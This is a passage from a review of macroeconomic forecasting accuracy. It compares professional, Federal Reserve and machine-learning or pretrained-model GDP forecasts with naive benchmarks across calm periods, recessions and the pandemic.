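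Their main benchmark was no change, meaning growth in the year before the target year. Twelve months before the end of the year, the forecasts beat it in 16 of the 18 countries, with a median Theil's U of 0.73. At 24 months they beat it in only four: Canada, Denmark, Germany and the United States. (The paper's abstract counts seven, because it includes three countries with ratios between 1.00 and 1.02.)

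This comparison is unfair at 24 months because the year before the target year has just begun and forecasters don't yet know its growth rate. Isiklar and Lahiri therefore also tested two rules that forecasters could have used. One predicts the growth rate from two years before the target year, and the other predicts average growth over ten years. In most cases the forecasts beat both rules at every horizon.

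The ten-year average is a constant-growth benchmark, so this result counts against the sceptics. But Isiklar and Lahiri give no error ratios or significance tests for it, and a ten-year average adjusts slowly when growth changes permanently. The panels' initial forecasts rose over the 1990s for Ireland and fell for Japan. Professionals may improve on the benchmark two years ahead by noticing that average growth has shifted, even if they cannot tell which quarters will be strong or weak.

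The Economist's *GDP predictions are reliable only in the short term*, published in December 2018, analysed 100,000 forecasts of annual growth that banks and consultancies made for 15 rich countries over 20 years. The average absolute error was 0.4 percentage points four months before the end of the year being forecast, 0.8 points 12 months before, and 1.3 points 22 months before. At 22 months, the forecasts were no better than repeating the previous year's growth rate. If "previous year" means the year before the one being forecast, this benchmark used information the forecasters lacked, because that year still had ten months to run.

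Forecasters need almost no foresight to achieve the small error at four months. They made those predictions in early September, by which time most rich countries have published growth for the second quarter. If growth varies randomly from quarter to quarter, data through the second quarter determine 89 percent of the variance of calendar-year growth. A forecaster who assumed average growth for the remaining two quarters would then miss by about a third as much as one who knew nothing about the year, or a little over 0.4 points instead of 1.3.

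The Economist also found that the best forecasters in its database rarely repeated their success. A user therefore could not have done much better by following the forecasters with the best records, and much of the difference between forecasters' records was probably luck.

### Private forecasts and persistence

Stark's figures for the Survey of Professional Forecasters test the common claim that the median private forecast a year ahead only matches persistence, or no change, because he compares the panel with both the no-change rule and autoregressions on real-time data. He evaluates forecasts of quarterly growth for the 92 quarters from 1985 to 2007. The table gives MSE ratios, which are his RMSE ratios squared, with the first official estimate of each quarter as the outcome. The third column shows the ratio expected for a plain average against no-change if growth followed an AR(1) with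 φ = 0.35.

| h | SPF against no-change | Plain average against no-change, in theory | SPF against autoregression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.96 |

The claim that growth forecasts rarely beat simple benchmarks beyond the next quarter or two does not hold for these data. Four quarters ahead, the panel's mean squared error was 46 percent lower than that of the no-change rule, with a p-value of 0.003. The advantage was significant at the 5 percent level for all five versions of actual growth that Stark tried.

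But any sensible constant would have had the same advantage. From the next quarter onward, the panel's ratios against no-change are slightly higher than a plain average should achieve. Stark attributes the easy win over no-change to the low persistence of quarterly growth. Against the autoregression, the panel gained 4 percent at h = 4, with a p-value of 0.71. The result ranged from an 8 percent gain to a 4 percent loss, depending on which version of the data counts as the outcome. Correctly stated, the claim is that private forecasts a year ahead only match an autoregression, which is close to the average at that horizon.

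On first-release data, only the current-quarter forecast beat the autoregression significantly. Its gain of 35 percent shrank to 17 percent, with a p-value of 0.17, when Stark used the figures available in 2010. For the next quarter, the gain was between 8 and 15 percent on all five versions of the data but never close to significant. The five versions use the same forecasts of the same quarters, so their agreement adds little evidence. The panel may well have had useful information about the next quarter, but a gain of this size is hard to confirm with 92 forecasts.

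The same economists did much better with unemployment. Four quarters ahead, their mean squared error was about half the autoregression's, with a p-value of 0.003. It was still 37 percent lower when Stark added the latest monthly unemployment figures to the benchmark. Their weak results on growth therefore probably have more to do with the difficulty of forecasting growth than with carelessness or poor information.

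A longer sample shows a similar contrast between growth and prices. Doelp (2023), in *Forecast Accuracy and Forecaster Disagreement in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, compared the survey with a real-time AR(1) for 1985 to 2017. For nominal GDP, which includes price changes, the survey and the benchmark differed significantly in accuracy at every horizon. Doelp also tested whether the survey's accuracy relative to the benchmark depended on how much the panelists had disagreed, and found many significant results for the GDP price index and nominal GDP but few for real GDP. He suggests that prices account for the pattern in nominal GDP, so success in forecasting nominal GDP does not imply success in forecasting real growth.

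The Philadelphia Fed still publishes statistics comparing the survey's errors with those of no-change and autoregressive benchmarks. Every sample in this section, including Stark's and Doelp's, ends before the pandemic.

### The Federal Reserve and other official forecasters

The Federal Reserve's large staff follows incoming data closely and prepares a forecast, long called the Greenbook, before each meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates. Chang and Hanson (2015), in *The Accuracy of Forecasts Prepared for the Federal Open Market Committee*, compared Greenbook forecasts of GDP, its main components, inflation and unemployment from 1997 to 2008 with three benchmarks: a random walk, an AR(1), and a weighted average of forecasts from simple models that use only a series' own past. The Greenbook was significantly more accurate at horizons of less than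 one quarter, but at least one benchmark typically did as well a year ahead.

If the Greenbook and the three benchmarks were equally accurate, the Greenbook would come first only a quarter of the time, and at least one benchmark would beat it by luck in the remaining cases. The result a year ahead therefore does not show that the staff's forecasts were worse. Chang and Hanson also found that the staff did relatively well on consumer spending and poorly on inventories and government spending.

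In 2007 Jon Faust and Jonathan Wright found much the same using Greenbook forecasts and real-time data going back to 1979. After they allowed for the staff's better estimate of the current quarter, the Greenbook had little advantage over an autoregression in forecasting GDP growth. VoxEU's *Whither macroeconomics?*, which draws on their work, refers to the "surprising success" of naive forecasts.

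The Fed also uses past errors to show how uncertain its projections are. *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* (2017), by David Reifschneider and Peter Tulip, calculates these errors for the FOMC, the Fed staff, the administration, the Congressional Budget Office and two private surveys. The forecasts cover real GDP growth from the fourth quarter of one year to the fourth quarter of the next, for 1996 to 2015. That growth had a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points, which is also the RMSE from always predicting the period's average. The table shows the ratio of the forecasters' average RMSE to 1.8, squared. The last column gives the same squared ratio for a forecaster who uses the published figures for quarters already reported and the average for the rest. This calculation assumes that quarterly growth is noise and the data are never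 revised.

| Forecast made in | h of the year's last quarter | Average RMSE | MSE ratio against the average | Published quarters plus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 of the year | 0 | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Q3 of the year | 1 | 1.26 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Q2 of the year | 2 | 1.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Q1 of the year | 3 | 1.62 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Q4 of the year before | 4 | 1.75 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Q3 of the year before | 5 | 1.96 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
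| Q2 of the year before | 6 | 2.06 | 1.31 | 1.00 |
| Q1 of the year before | 7 | 2.13 | 1.40 | 1.00 |

In the second half of the year, the forecasters did no better than this mechanical rule. This comparison understates their skill because the outcomes are BEA's April 2016 figures, while the forecasters had to work with data that BEA later revised. Their knowledge of the current quarter roughly made up for this disadvantage.

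The forecasters' skill is clearest in the first quarter, before BEA has published any of the year's growth, when they removed 19 percent of the variance. Knowing the current quarter perfectly, and nothing about the other three, would have removed 25 percent. In the fourth quarter of the previous year, before any of the four quarters had begun, they removed only about 5 percent. Because the standard deviation of 1.8 is rounded, the true value of that last figure could be anywhere from 0 to 10 percent.

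At longer horizons the forecasters did worse than the average, and Reifschneider and Tulip conclude that these forecasts had no predictive power. The average was calculated with hindsight, but over twenty years that advantage should amount to only about 5 percent of the variance, much less than the gap at the longest horizons. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because there are only twenty outcomes, including the financial crisis. The errors were considerably smaller from 1988 to 2007.

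Beyond a year, the average RMSE levels off near 2 percentage points. If errors are roughly normal, a forecast of 2 percent growth means there is about a two-in-three chance that actual growth will be between 0 and 4 percent, which could be anything from a stagnant year to a strong one.

Different forecasters predicted GDP growth about equally well. When they made comparable forecasts at about the same time, their root mean squared errors seldom differed by more than a tenth or two of a percentage point. The Fed staff was slightly more accurate late in the year, partly because it finished its forecasts later. The correlations between forecasters' errors were also high, typically between 0.85 and 0.98. Averaging cannot cancel shared errors, so combining many forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 lowers the root mean squared error by only about 5 percent.

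The earlier *Evaluating FOMC forecasts* was more favourable, finding that the output forecasts FOMC members have reported to Congress since 1979 were better than a naive model's and at least as good as private ones. But in Reifschneider and Tulip's sample, the FOMC's second-quarter forecasts of the next year's growth were less accurate than the average, with an RMSE of 2.02 compared with 1.8.

Official forecasters outside the United States have similar records. In 2012 Tulip and Stephanie Wallace found that the Reserve Bank of Australia's forecasts explained much of the variation in inflation but not in GDP growth. Reifschneider and Tulip cite a 2007 study by Lukas Vogel as evidence that forecasts for other large industrial economies also lack long-range predictive power. *Forecasting Some Low-Predictability Time Series Using Diffusion Indices* compared factor models with several alternatives,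 including the forecasts of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The factor models improved accuracy at short horizons, but the study found no evidence that they made forecasts of output growth useful any further ahead.

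## How the result changes between calm and turbulent periods

Many of the weakest forecasting records come from calm years. Stark's comparison of the SPF with an autoregression covers 1985 to 2007, and Chang and Hanson's test of the Greenbook starts in 1997. Both samples begin during the Great Moderation in the US economy. *Has Output Become More Predictable?* (Tulip 2005) reports that the standard deviation of quarterly growth was less than half as large in 1984–2004 as in 1947–1983.

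Forecasters' errors also shrank, but this does not show that they became more skilful, because average growth is also a better forecast when growth stays close to its average. The sceptics' claim depends on whether the forecasters' predictions improved more than this simple benchmark did.

### Before and after 1985

D'Agostino and colleagues split the data at 1985. They use a set of 131 monthly US series to forecast nine of them with an autoregression, a factor model and a pooled forecast. The pooled forecast is the average of 130 forecasts, each of which adds one other series to the autoregression. Their naive benchmark for output is constant growth at the average rate of the past ten years, and for unemployment it is a constant change. The table gives the ratio of forecast MSE to the benchmark's MSE, twelve months ahead, for their four measures of real activity.

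| | Autoregression, 1971–84 | 1985–2002 | Factor model, 1971–84 | 1985–2002 | Pooled forecast, 1971–84 | 1985–2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 1.22 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Personal income | 0.97 | 1.07 | 0.84 | 1.09 | 0.87 | 1.02 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Employment | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

The methods that use many series lost the most relative to the average. Before 1985, the factor model's mean squared error for industrial production was less than half that of the average. Afterwards, it was 22 percent higher than the average's. The factor model's error fell by about a quarter between the two periods, but the average's fell by almost three-quarters.

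Employment, the exception, remained predictable a year ahead, and the plain autoregression beat the average by more after 1985 than before. Predictability therefore did not decline equally across the economy, and good forecasts of employment are weak evidence that output can be forecast well. None of the four series is GDP, and D'Agostino and colleagues used revised data for this part of the study.

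For GDP itself (gross national product before 1992), they tested the Greenbook and the SPF, with a benchmark calculated from real-time data. The target is growth over one to four quarters, starting with the current one. These are the MSE ratios:

| Growth over | Greenbook, 1975–84 | Greenbook, 1985–99 | SPF, 1975–84 | SPF, 1985–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current quarter | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
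| Two quarters | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Three quarters | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Four quarters | 0.42 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.74 |

Every ratio in the early period is significantly below 1, but none in the later period is. D'Agostino and colleagues conclude that since 1985 no forecast has been "better than tossing a coin" beyond the current quarter. Their table supports a weaker conclusion, because the later ratios are all still below 1, by as much as 30 percent, and sixty quarters are too few to test gains that size reliably. For output, even the current-quarter ratios are not significantly below 1, although they exclude that quarter from their conclusion.

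The later ratios also don't show that forecasters could predict growth a year ahead, because every row includes the current quarter. If quarterly growth were noise, a forecaster who knew the current quarter's growth exactly and nothing about later quarters would have a ratio of 0.75 for growth over four quarters. Under the same assumption, the SPF's far less accurate nowcast, with a ratio of 0.77 for the current quarter, would lead to a four-quarter ratio of about 0.94, compared with the actual 0.74.

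The benchmark may explain part of this gap. Its MSE for annualised growth over four quarters was 2.0, but it would have been about 0.9, a quarter of the one-quarter figure, if its errors in successive quarters had been unrelated. Either growth was unusually persistent in those years, or the ten-year average lagged behind a shift in average growth that the panel had noticed.

The results for the whole period from 1975 to 1999 show how much weight turbulent years carry. A pooled MSE ratio is a weighted average of the ratios in the two periods:

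pooled ratio = w × (ratio in turbulent years) + (1 − w) × (ratio in calm years)

The weight w is the turbulent years' share of the benchmark's total squared error. For growth over four quarters, the benchmark's MSE was 13.18 in the 40 early quarters and 2.03 in the 60 later ones, so w is 527 / (527 + 122), or 81 percent. The Greenbook's pooled ratio is therefore 0.81 × 0.42 + 0.19 × 0.89 = 0.51, which matches the published figure. Over the full 25 years, the Fed staff's squared error was about half the benchmark's, but in the most recent 15 years it was only 11 percent lower.

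D'Agostino and colleagues chose 1985 because volatility fell around then. The result does not seem to depend on that date. In a later version of the paper, they cite Barbara Rossi and Tatevik Sekhposyan, who searched for the date when relative forecast accuracy changed and also found the mid-1980s for several series.

### One quarter at a time

D'Agostino and Whelan (2007), in *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation*, avoid the problem of cumulative horizons by scoring each quarter's growth separately. Their forecasts run from the last quarter of 1974 to the last quarter of 2001, and they split the sample at the end of 1991. Their benchmark is the average growth rate in the data available when each forecast was made.

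| h | Greenbook, 1974–91 | SPF, 1974–91 | Greenbook, 1992–2001 | SPF, 1992–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 1.23 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.29 | 1.06 |

In the calm decade, neither forecaster beat the average for any quarter after the current one. In the earlier, turbulent period, both beat it at every horizon, but the gains beyond the current quarter were only 9 to 29 percent, and none was significant at the 5 percent level.

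A few extreme quarters also influence these ratios. Each horizon in the early period has 69 forecasts, but the quarters being forecast shift later as the horizon grows. The current-quarter forecasts cover the last quarter of 1974 and the first of 1975, when output was collapsing. The next-quarter forecasts include only the first quarter of 1975, and the forecasts for two quarters ahead include neither. The benchmark's MSE falls from 18.86 to 16.69 to 13.48 across these horizons, which implies that those two quarters accounted for more than 25% of its squared error for the current quarter. Forecasters' apparent loss of skill between the current quarter and two quarters ahead may partly reflect this change of sample.

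The Greenbook's 1.29 at h = 4 is the only ratio in the later period that differs significantly from 1 at the 5 percent level. In a regression of growth on the Greenbook and SPF forecasts, the Greenbook's coefficient at that horizon fell from 0.76 in the earlier period to −0.97 in the later one, so for a given SPF forecast, a more optimistic Greenbook forecast tended to precede weaker growth. This probably reflects the events of one decade more than the staff's methods. Tulip's charts show that the staff missed both the boom of the 1990s and the downturn that followed, and such errors are unlikely to average out over only forty quarters.

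D'Agostino and Whelan also found that the Fed had lost most of its lead over private forecasters. Ekşi, Orman and Taş (2017), however, allowed the relationship to change gradually over a longer sample, 1974 to 2009, and found that the Greenbook remained more accurate than commercial forecasts at all horizons, though by less at longer ones. This disagreement has little bearing on the sceptics' claim, because the better of two forecasters can still be less accurate than the average.

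Tulip measured the same change by comparing the Greenbook's errors with the variance of growth before and after 1984. For growth over four quarters, the forecasts' MSE fell to 37 percent of its earlier level and the variance fell to 20 percent, so the MSE nearly doubled relative to the variance. For growth over eight quarters, the MSE more than tripled. This increase is weak evidence, however, because the early period contains only four forecasts at that range, all unusually accurate. Tulip estimates that chance would produce an increase at least this large about 15 percent of the time.

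How good the eight-quarter forecasts look also depends heavily on the decade. From 1980 to 2001 their MSE was 7.9, compared with a variance of 9.7, and the slope in a regression of growth on the forecast was 0.95, close to the ideal of 1. For 1992 to 2001 alone, the slope was negative. Tulip allows that the poor later record may have been bad luck, but still concludes in the journal version, *Has the Economy Become More Predictable?* (2009), that the predictable component of output and inflation had "virtually disappeared".

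*Macroeconomic Volatility, Predictability and Uncertainty in the Great Moderation* (Campbell, 2004) finds that private forecasters had a similar experience. The table gives the predictable share for the median SPF forecast and for an AR(1), with the sample split in the third quarter of 1984.

| | SPF, 1969–84 | SPF, 1984–2003 | AR(1), 1969–84 | AR(1), 1984–2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly growth | 30% | −4% | 7% | 5% |
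| Annual growth | 28% | −17% | −4% | 6% |

Campbell estimated the AR(1) on the full sample of revised data, which no forecaster had at the time. The comparison therefore favors the AR(1), both in the early period, when the panel was more accurate, and in the later one, when it was less accurate. The panel's early lead came partly from recessions. In 1980 it predicted nearly all of the fall in output, while the AR(1) predicted slight growth.

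Forecasters in the SPF also give the probability that output will fall in the next quarter. In the autoregression, this probability drops sharply after the mid-1980s because the shocks are smaller. The forecasters' answers show no such drop, so they did not become more confident as the economy calmed down.

### The term spread's record

The term spread accounts for much of the advantage that models lost. Stock and Watson had already found that it stopped improving forecasts of US growth after 1984. D'Agostino and colleagues ranked 130 predictors by how well each alone forecast each series a year ahead. Before 1985, seven of the ten best predictors of industrial production were spreads between a longer-term interest rate and the federal funds rate, the overnight rate that the Fed controls. The best, which used the ten-year government bond rate, had an MSE ratio of 0.39.

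After 1985 only one of those spreads remained in the top ten, with a ratio of 0.97. The best predictor was now the consumer price of medical care, at 0.86. There is no obvious reason why medical prices should predict factory output, and the best of 130 candidates can easily reach a ratio like that by luck.

The factor model had relied heavily on the eight spreads among its 131 series. When D'Agostino and colleagues removed them from the data for 1971–84, the model's ratio for industrial production rose from 0.43 to 0.66, which erased about 40 percent of its gain. After 1985, removing them made almost no difference.

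The change may depend partly on the kind of recession. In *Boosting Recessions*, Ng (2014) used a method that selects predictors from a large set and found that the usefulness of interest-rate spreads varied from one recession to the next. The spreads were uninformative for the two most recent recessions in the sample, while some employment series helped.

### Expansions and recessions

Recessions were more frequent and deeper before 1985 than in the two decades after, so splitting the results by date partly splits them by business cycle phase. In *Forecasting Output*, Chauvet and Potter (2013) compared forecasts in expansions and recessions directly, using only the data available at the time of each forecast. Simple autoregressions were the most accurate in expansions. Most models did badly in recessions. The most accurate in recessions was a factor model that allows the economy to behave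 differently in the two phases, and the Blue Chip survey was nearly as accurate.

Chauvet and Potter see large gains from using one model in normal times and another in periods of abrupt change. To get those gains, a forecaster has to know which kind of period is coming, which is most of the difficulty. This may be possible for the current quarter, because monthly data show signs of a recession already under way, but it is much harder a year ahead.

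Scoring forecasts only in recessions also favors pessimistic forecasters. Suppose growth is −2 percent in recession quarters, which are 12 percent of the total, and 3.5 percent in all others. Average growth is then 2.84 percent. Someone who predicts 1 percent every quarter has a squared error of 9 in recessions, 62 percent lower than the 23.4 from predicting the average. Over all quarters, however, this forecaster's mean squared error is about twice as large as that from predicting the average. Smaller errors in recessions therefore count as skill only if larger errors in expansions do not offset them.

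Kotchoni and Stevanovic (2025), in *State-Dependent Forecasting of Economic Activity*, build a model that tries to turn pessimistic only when there is reason to. It works in two steps:

probability of recession = Φ(c₀ + c₁ × term spread)

growth forecast = a + b × latest growth + d × probability of recession

The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When long-term interest rates are well above short-term ones, the probability is near zero and small changes in the spread barely affect the forecast. As the spread turns negative, the probability rises, which lowers the growth forecast because d is negative. In a linear model, a given change in the spread would have the same effect at all times.

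They ran the model on real-time data from the fourth quarter of 1981 to the fourth quarter of 2015. They updated the coefficients only when the National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates American recessions, announced a turning point. The table gives MSE ratios at h = 3, which they call four quarters ahead, with forecasts compared against the latest revised GDP figures. The Markov-switching model in the last row uses past growth to estimate whether the economy is in a recession.

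| Benchmark | All quarters | Recession quarters |
|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Linear model with the term spread | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Markov-switching model | 0.68 | 0.70 |

A 13 percent gain over an autoregression in forecasting growth three quarters after the current one is larger than most forecasters achieve. Its p-value of 0.046 comes from a Clark–West test, which checks whether a model adds predictive information, not whether its forecasts are more accurate. The gain also depends on which data count as the outcome. When Kotchoni and Stevanovic used the first published growth rates, the autoregression was more accurate at every horizon over the full period.

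If the recession quarters accounted for 47 percent of the autoregression's squared error, a ratio of 0.73 in recessions and 1.00 in expansions would give the overall 0.87, and the model's whole gain would have come from recessions. If they accounted for more, the model did worse than the autoregression in expansions. There were only 16 recession quarters, from four recessions, and Kotchoni and Stevanovic advise caution about significance tests on so few. Five of those quarters belong to the recession of 1981–82, when by all accounts the term spread still worked well.

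The recession that began at the end of 2007 is a better test of whether the spread kept any value. The model's real-time recession probabilities put the peak risk in the first quarter of 2008, one quarter after the official start. This fits poorly with Ng's finding that spreads were uninformative in recent recessions. The model was much worse at predicting the recession's depth. Growth fell far below its central forecast, and by the winter of 2008–09 was closer to a pessimistic version that assumed a recession would occur. The autoregression's forecasts stayed roughly flat, while the Markov-switching model reacted only in early 2009, a quarter before the recession ended.

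### Recessions that forecasters missed

Professional forecasters rarely predict recessions in advance. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) examined GDP forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. According to BNN Bloomberg (2019), the sample contained 153 recessions, and the private-sector consensus had predicted only five of them by April of the year before, three to six quarters ahead.

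An and colleagues found that forecasters generally knew a recession year would be different from other years, but underestimated the slump by a wide margin until the year was almost over. Forecasters revised their predictions faster than in normal years, but still too slowly. Private and official forecasts were nearly identical, and both also missed strong booms. Earlier work by Loungani, Herman Stekler and Natalia Tamirisa had reached similar conclusions. Naked Capitalism's *There Will Be Growth in the Spring* reports that the failure was not limited to 2008 and persisted when recessions were dated with quarterly data.

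The figure of five out of 153 makes forecasters look more ignorant than they are. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If growth will be −2 percent in a recession and 3 percent otherwise, a forecaster who sees a 30 percent chance of recession should predict 1.5 percent growth. The forecast should be negative only if the chance of recession exceeds 60 percent. Recessions occurred in roughly one country-year in ten, so even a forecaster who could tell that the risk had tripled to about 30 percent would not have predicted one.

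A count of missed recessions also leaves out false alarms, so a forecaster who predicted a recession every year would miss none of the 153. The MSE ratio penalises both kinds of mistake, which makes it a fairer test, although extreme quarters can distort it.

### What 1974, 2008 and 2020 do to an average

In May 1974 the Fed staff predicted that output would grow by 1.8 percent over the four quarters to early 1975, but it fell by 6.1 percent. Tulip calculates that this error was 4.2 times the standard deviation of the staff's four-quarter errors. Leaving out the forecasts for the four quarters from the third of 1974 to the second of 1975 lowers the mean squared error for the period before 1984 by about 40 percent. The later mean squared error is then 61 percent of the earlier one instead of 37 percent. Much of the apparent improvement in the staff's accuracy therefore depended on one episode.

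The 2008 recession had a smaller but similar effect on later evaluations. In *Forecasting GDP Growth with NIPA Aggregates*, for example, much of the gain over an AR(2) came from recession quarters, so the same models can rank differently depending on whether the test period ends in 2007 or 2010.

The pandemic had a far larger effect. Real GDP fell at an annual rate of about 30 percent in the second quarter of 2020 and grew at about 33 percent in the third. A constant forecast of 3 percent missed by 33 and 30 points, and the squared errors add up to about 2,000. In D'Agostino and Whelan's calm decade, the average's squared error was about 4.5 per quarter. The two pandemic quarters therefore add as much squared error as about 440 calm ones, or 110 years of data.

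A hypothetical forecaster shows how this affects a test. Over 100 ordinary quarters, the forecaster has the same MSE as the constant forecast, 4.5. In mid-February 2020, the forecaster still expects normal growth. By mid-May, monthly data clearly show the collapse, and the forecaster estimates it to within 5 percentage points and predicts a 10 percent rebound for the next quarter. In mid-August, the forecaster estimates the rebound to within 5 percentage points as well.

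| h | MSE ratio, all 102 quarters | MSE ratio, without 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the pandemic included, this forecaster appears excellent for the current quarter, useful for the next and uninformative after that. Sceptics describe the same pattern, but here it comes entirely from two quarters of data.

These gains would not be significant in a Diebold–Mariano test. When the whole advantage comes from one quarter, as it does at h = 1, the test statistic is about 1 however large the advantage, because the outlier raises the standard error in proportion to the mean. At h = 0, two quarters with equally large gains bring the statistic to about 1.4, still below the 1.645 that a one-sided 5 percent test requires. The pandemic can therefore greatly improve a forecaster's ratio without making the gain statistically significant.

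Researchers can drop the extreme quarters, but they have to drop all of them. If they leave out only the collapse, the rebound still counts as much as 200 calm quarters. Scoring forecasts by absolute instead of squared errors reduces the problem, but the two quarters together would still count as much as about 37 ordinary ones if ordinary errors are roughly normal. Dropping the extreme quarters has a drawback, because central banks and finance ministries need good forecasts most in such quarters. Reporting results with and without them shows how much of a gain depends on the crisis.

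D'Agostino and colleagues argued in 2006 that institutions should keep investing in forecasts because their advantage appears when the economy is unstable. The financial crisis partly supported this argument. Private forecasts for the United States were informative up to two quarters ahead in Breitung and Knüppel's sample of 1996 to 2016, whereas the SPF had no advantage beyond the current quarter in 1992–2001. The tests and surveys differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. At longer horizons, forecasts did not regain the advantage they had in 1975–84. In Reifschneider and Tulip's sample, which includes the crisis, forecasts made before the year began were at best slightly better than the average.

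The kind of turbulence probably matters more than the amount. If all shocks doubled in size and nothing else changed, the errors of a good forecast and those of the average would grow by the same proportion, so their ratio would stay the same. Forecasters gain only when they can foresee the larger movements. In 1980 the panel foresaw most of the fall in output. In February 2020 forecasters could not have predicted from any economic indicator how far output would fall that spring, but by May they could see the collapse and expect at least some rebound.

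## Machine learning and pretrained forecasting models

Most of the models discussed so far are linear and fairly small. Machine learning methods let the data determine the shape of relationships, and some can handle hundreds of predictors. They could extend the forecasting horizon by finding non-linear patterns or making better use of a short history. Avoiding estimation error would not help much by itself. In the earlier AR(1) example with φ = 0.35, knowing the true coefficients removed 12 percent of the average's squared error for the current quarter (h = 0), 1.5 percent for the next quarter (h = 1) and almost nothing beyond that. A large gain at longer horizons would have to come from non-linear patterns or from data other than past growth.

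### How the models produce a forecast

A regression tree sorts past quarters into groups by a series of yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the term spread was negative. Its forecast is the average growth rate of the group that the current quarter falls into. A single tree tends to fit chance patterns in the sample, so forecasters combine many trees. A random forest averages the forecasts of hundreds of trees, each fitted to a different random part of the data.

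Gradient boosting adds small trees one after another, each fitted to the errors that remain. Suppose average growth is 3 percent, growth has been 2 points below that when orders were falling, and the model applies a tenth of each tree's correction. When orders fall, the forecast moves from 3 to 2.8 percent after one tree, 2.62 after two and 1.7 after ten. Stopping early keeps the forecast close to the average, which limits the error if the link with orders was a coincidence. A random forest's forecasts are averages of past growth rates, so it cannot predict a slump deeper than any in its data.

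A neural network passes the predictors through layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple non-linear function. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the forecast errors. With enough weights, a network can approximate almost any relationship. But even a small network may have a million weights, and the US quarterly GDP series has only about 320 observations.

Pretrained models get around this shortage by learning their weights from other series. Their developers train them on large collections of data from fields such as energy, retail and weather, and users then apply them to a new series without further training, which is called zero-shot forecasting. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* describes three of them:

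- Chronos, from Amazon, rescales a series and rounds each value to one of 4,096 levels. It then predicts the next level much as a language model predicts the next word, adds it to the series and repeats the step until it reaches the horizon.
- Moirai, from Salesforce, cuts a series into segments and produces a probability distribution for the future values.
- TimeGPT, from the company Nixtla, learned from more than 100 billion data points and outputs the whole forecast path.

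All three use the transformer, the network design behind large language models. Without estimating anything from GDP data, a model trained this way can learn that the best forecast of a noisy series stays close to its average, but training on electricity demand gives it no information about what will happen to the American economy next year.

### Two forms of leakage

A test of a pretrained model can fail to be out-of-sample even when the researcher follows the rules, because the model's weights contain information from years after the forecast date. *MACROCAST* distinguishes two forms of this leakage.

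Temporal contamination means that a model was trained on the outcomes it is supposed to predict. A model trained on public data up to 2024 may have seen US output for 2008 and 2009. If a researcher gives it the figures up to mid-2008 and compares its forecast with what followed, its accuracy may partly reflect memory.

Revision bias arises when a model is trained on revised figures, because it can then learn relationships that were not visible in the first releases. In the earlier test of oil prices, using revised data turned a 7 percent loss into a 3 percent gain for forecasts a year ahead.

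Both forms usually make a model look better than it is, so a good score is weak evidence of skill if the model may have been exposed to the outcomes. If such a model still scores poorly, that is fairly strong evidence that the series is hard to forecast.

Retraining the model for every forecast date would remove the problem, but most institutions can't afford to do this for models with hundreds of millions of weights.

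### A real-time test on US monthly data

Andrea Carriero, Davide Pettenuzzo and Shubhranshu Shekhar designed the model in *MACROCAST*, published in June 2026, to rule out both forms of leakage. It has about one million weights, compared with 120 million for Chronos-2, a newer version of Chronos. They first trained it only on artificial data, using roughly ten million series with trends, cycles, sudden breaks and outliers. This took about 28 hours on a single graphics processor.

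For each month of the test, they then fitted Bayesian VARs, factor models and autoregressions to that month's data vintage and used these to simulate histories of the economy. They added histories made by joining random blocks of the same vintage. Training the model further on all these histories took nine minutes per vintage.

The test covers 123 monthly US series and about 300 forecast dates, from August 1999 to December 2024. The benchmark is an AR(1) re-estimated on each vintage, and forecasts are compared with the figures available about six months after the month being forecast. The results exclude forecasts for January to June 2020. Horizons are in months, with the current month as 0, so six months is about two quarters. The table gives the median RMSE ratio against the AR(1) across all series.

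| Model | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACROCAST | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| Moirai 2 (small) | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.002 | 1.003 |
| Factor model | 0.979 | 1.004 | 1.005 | 1.007 |
| Bayesian VAR | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.013 | 1.029 |

The new model was more accurate than the older multivariate ones, mainly because it rarely did much worse than the AR(1). At twelve months it beat the AR(1) for about three-quarters of the series, while the Bayesian VAR did so for 17 percent. But its mean squared error was typically only 5.7 percent lower than the AR(1)'s at one month, 1.6 percent lower at six and 1 percent lower at twelve. A slightly better estimate of each series' average could alone produce a 1 percent gain.

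GDP is not in the panel, because the series are monthly. The closest substitute with detailed results is industrial production, and the target is growth in a single month, so overlapping periods do not inflate the scores. These are its RMSE ratios:

| Model | Current month | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACROCAST | 0.952 | 0.987 | 0.974 | 0.992 | 0.998 | 1.002 |
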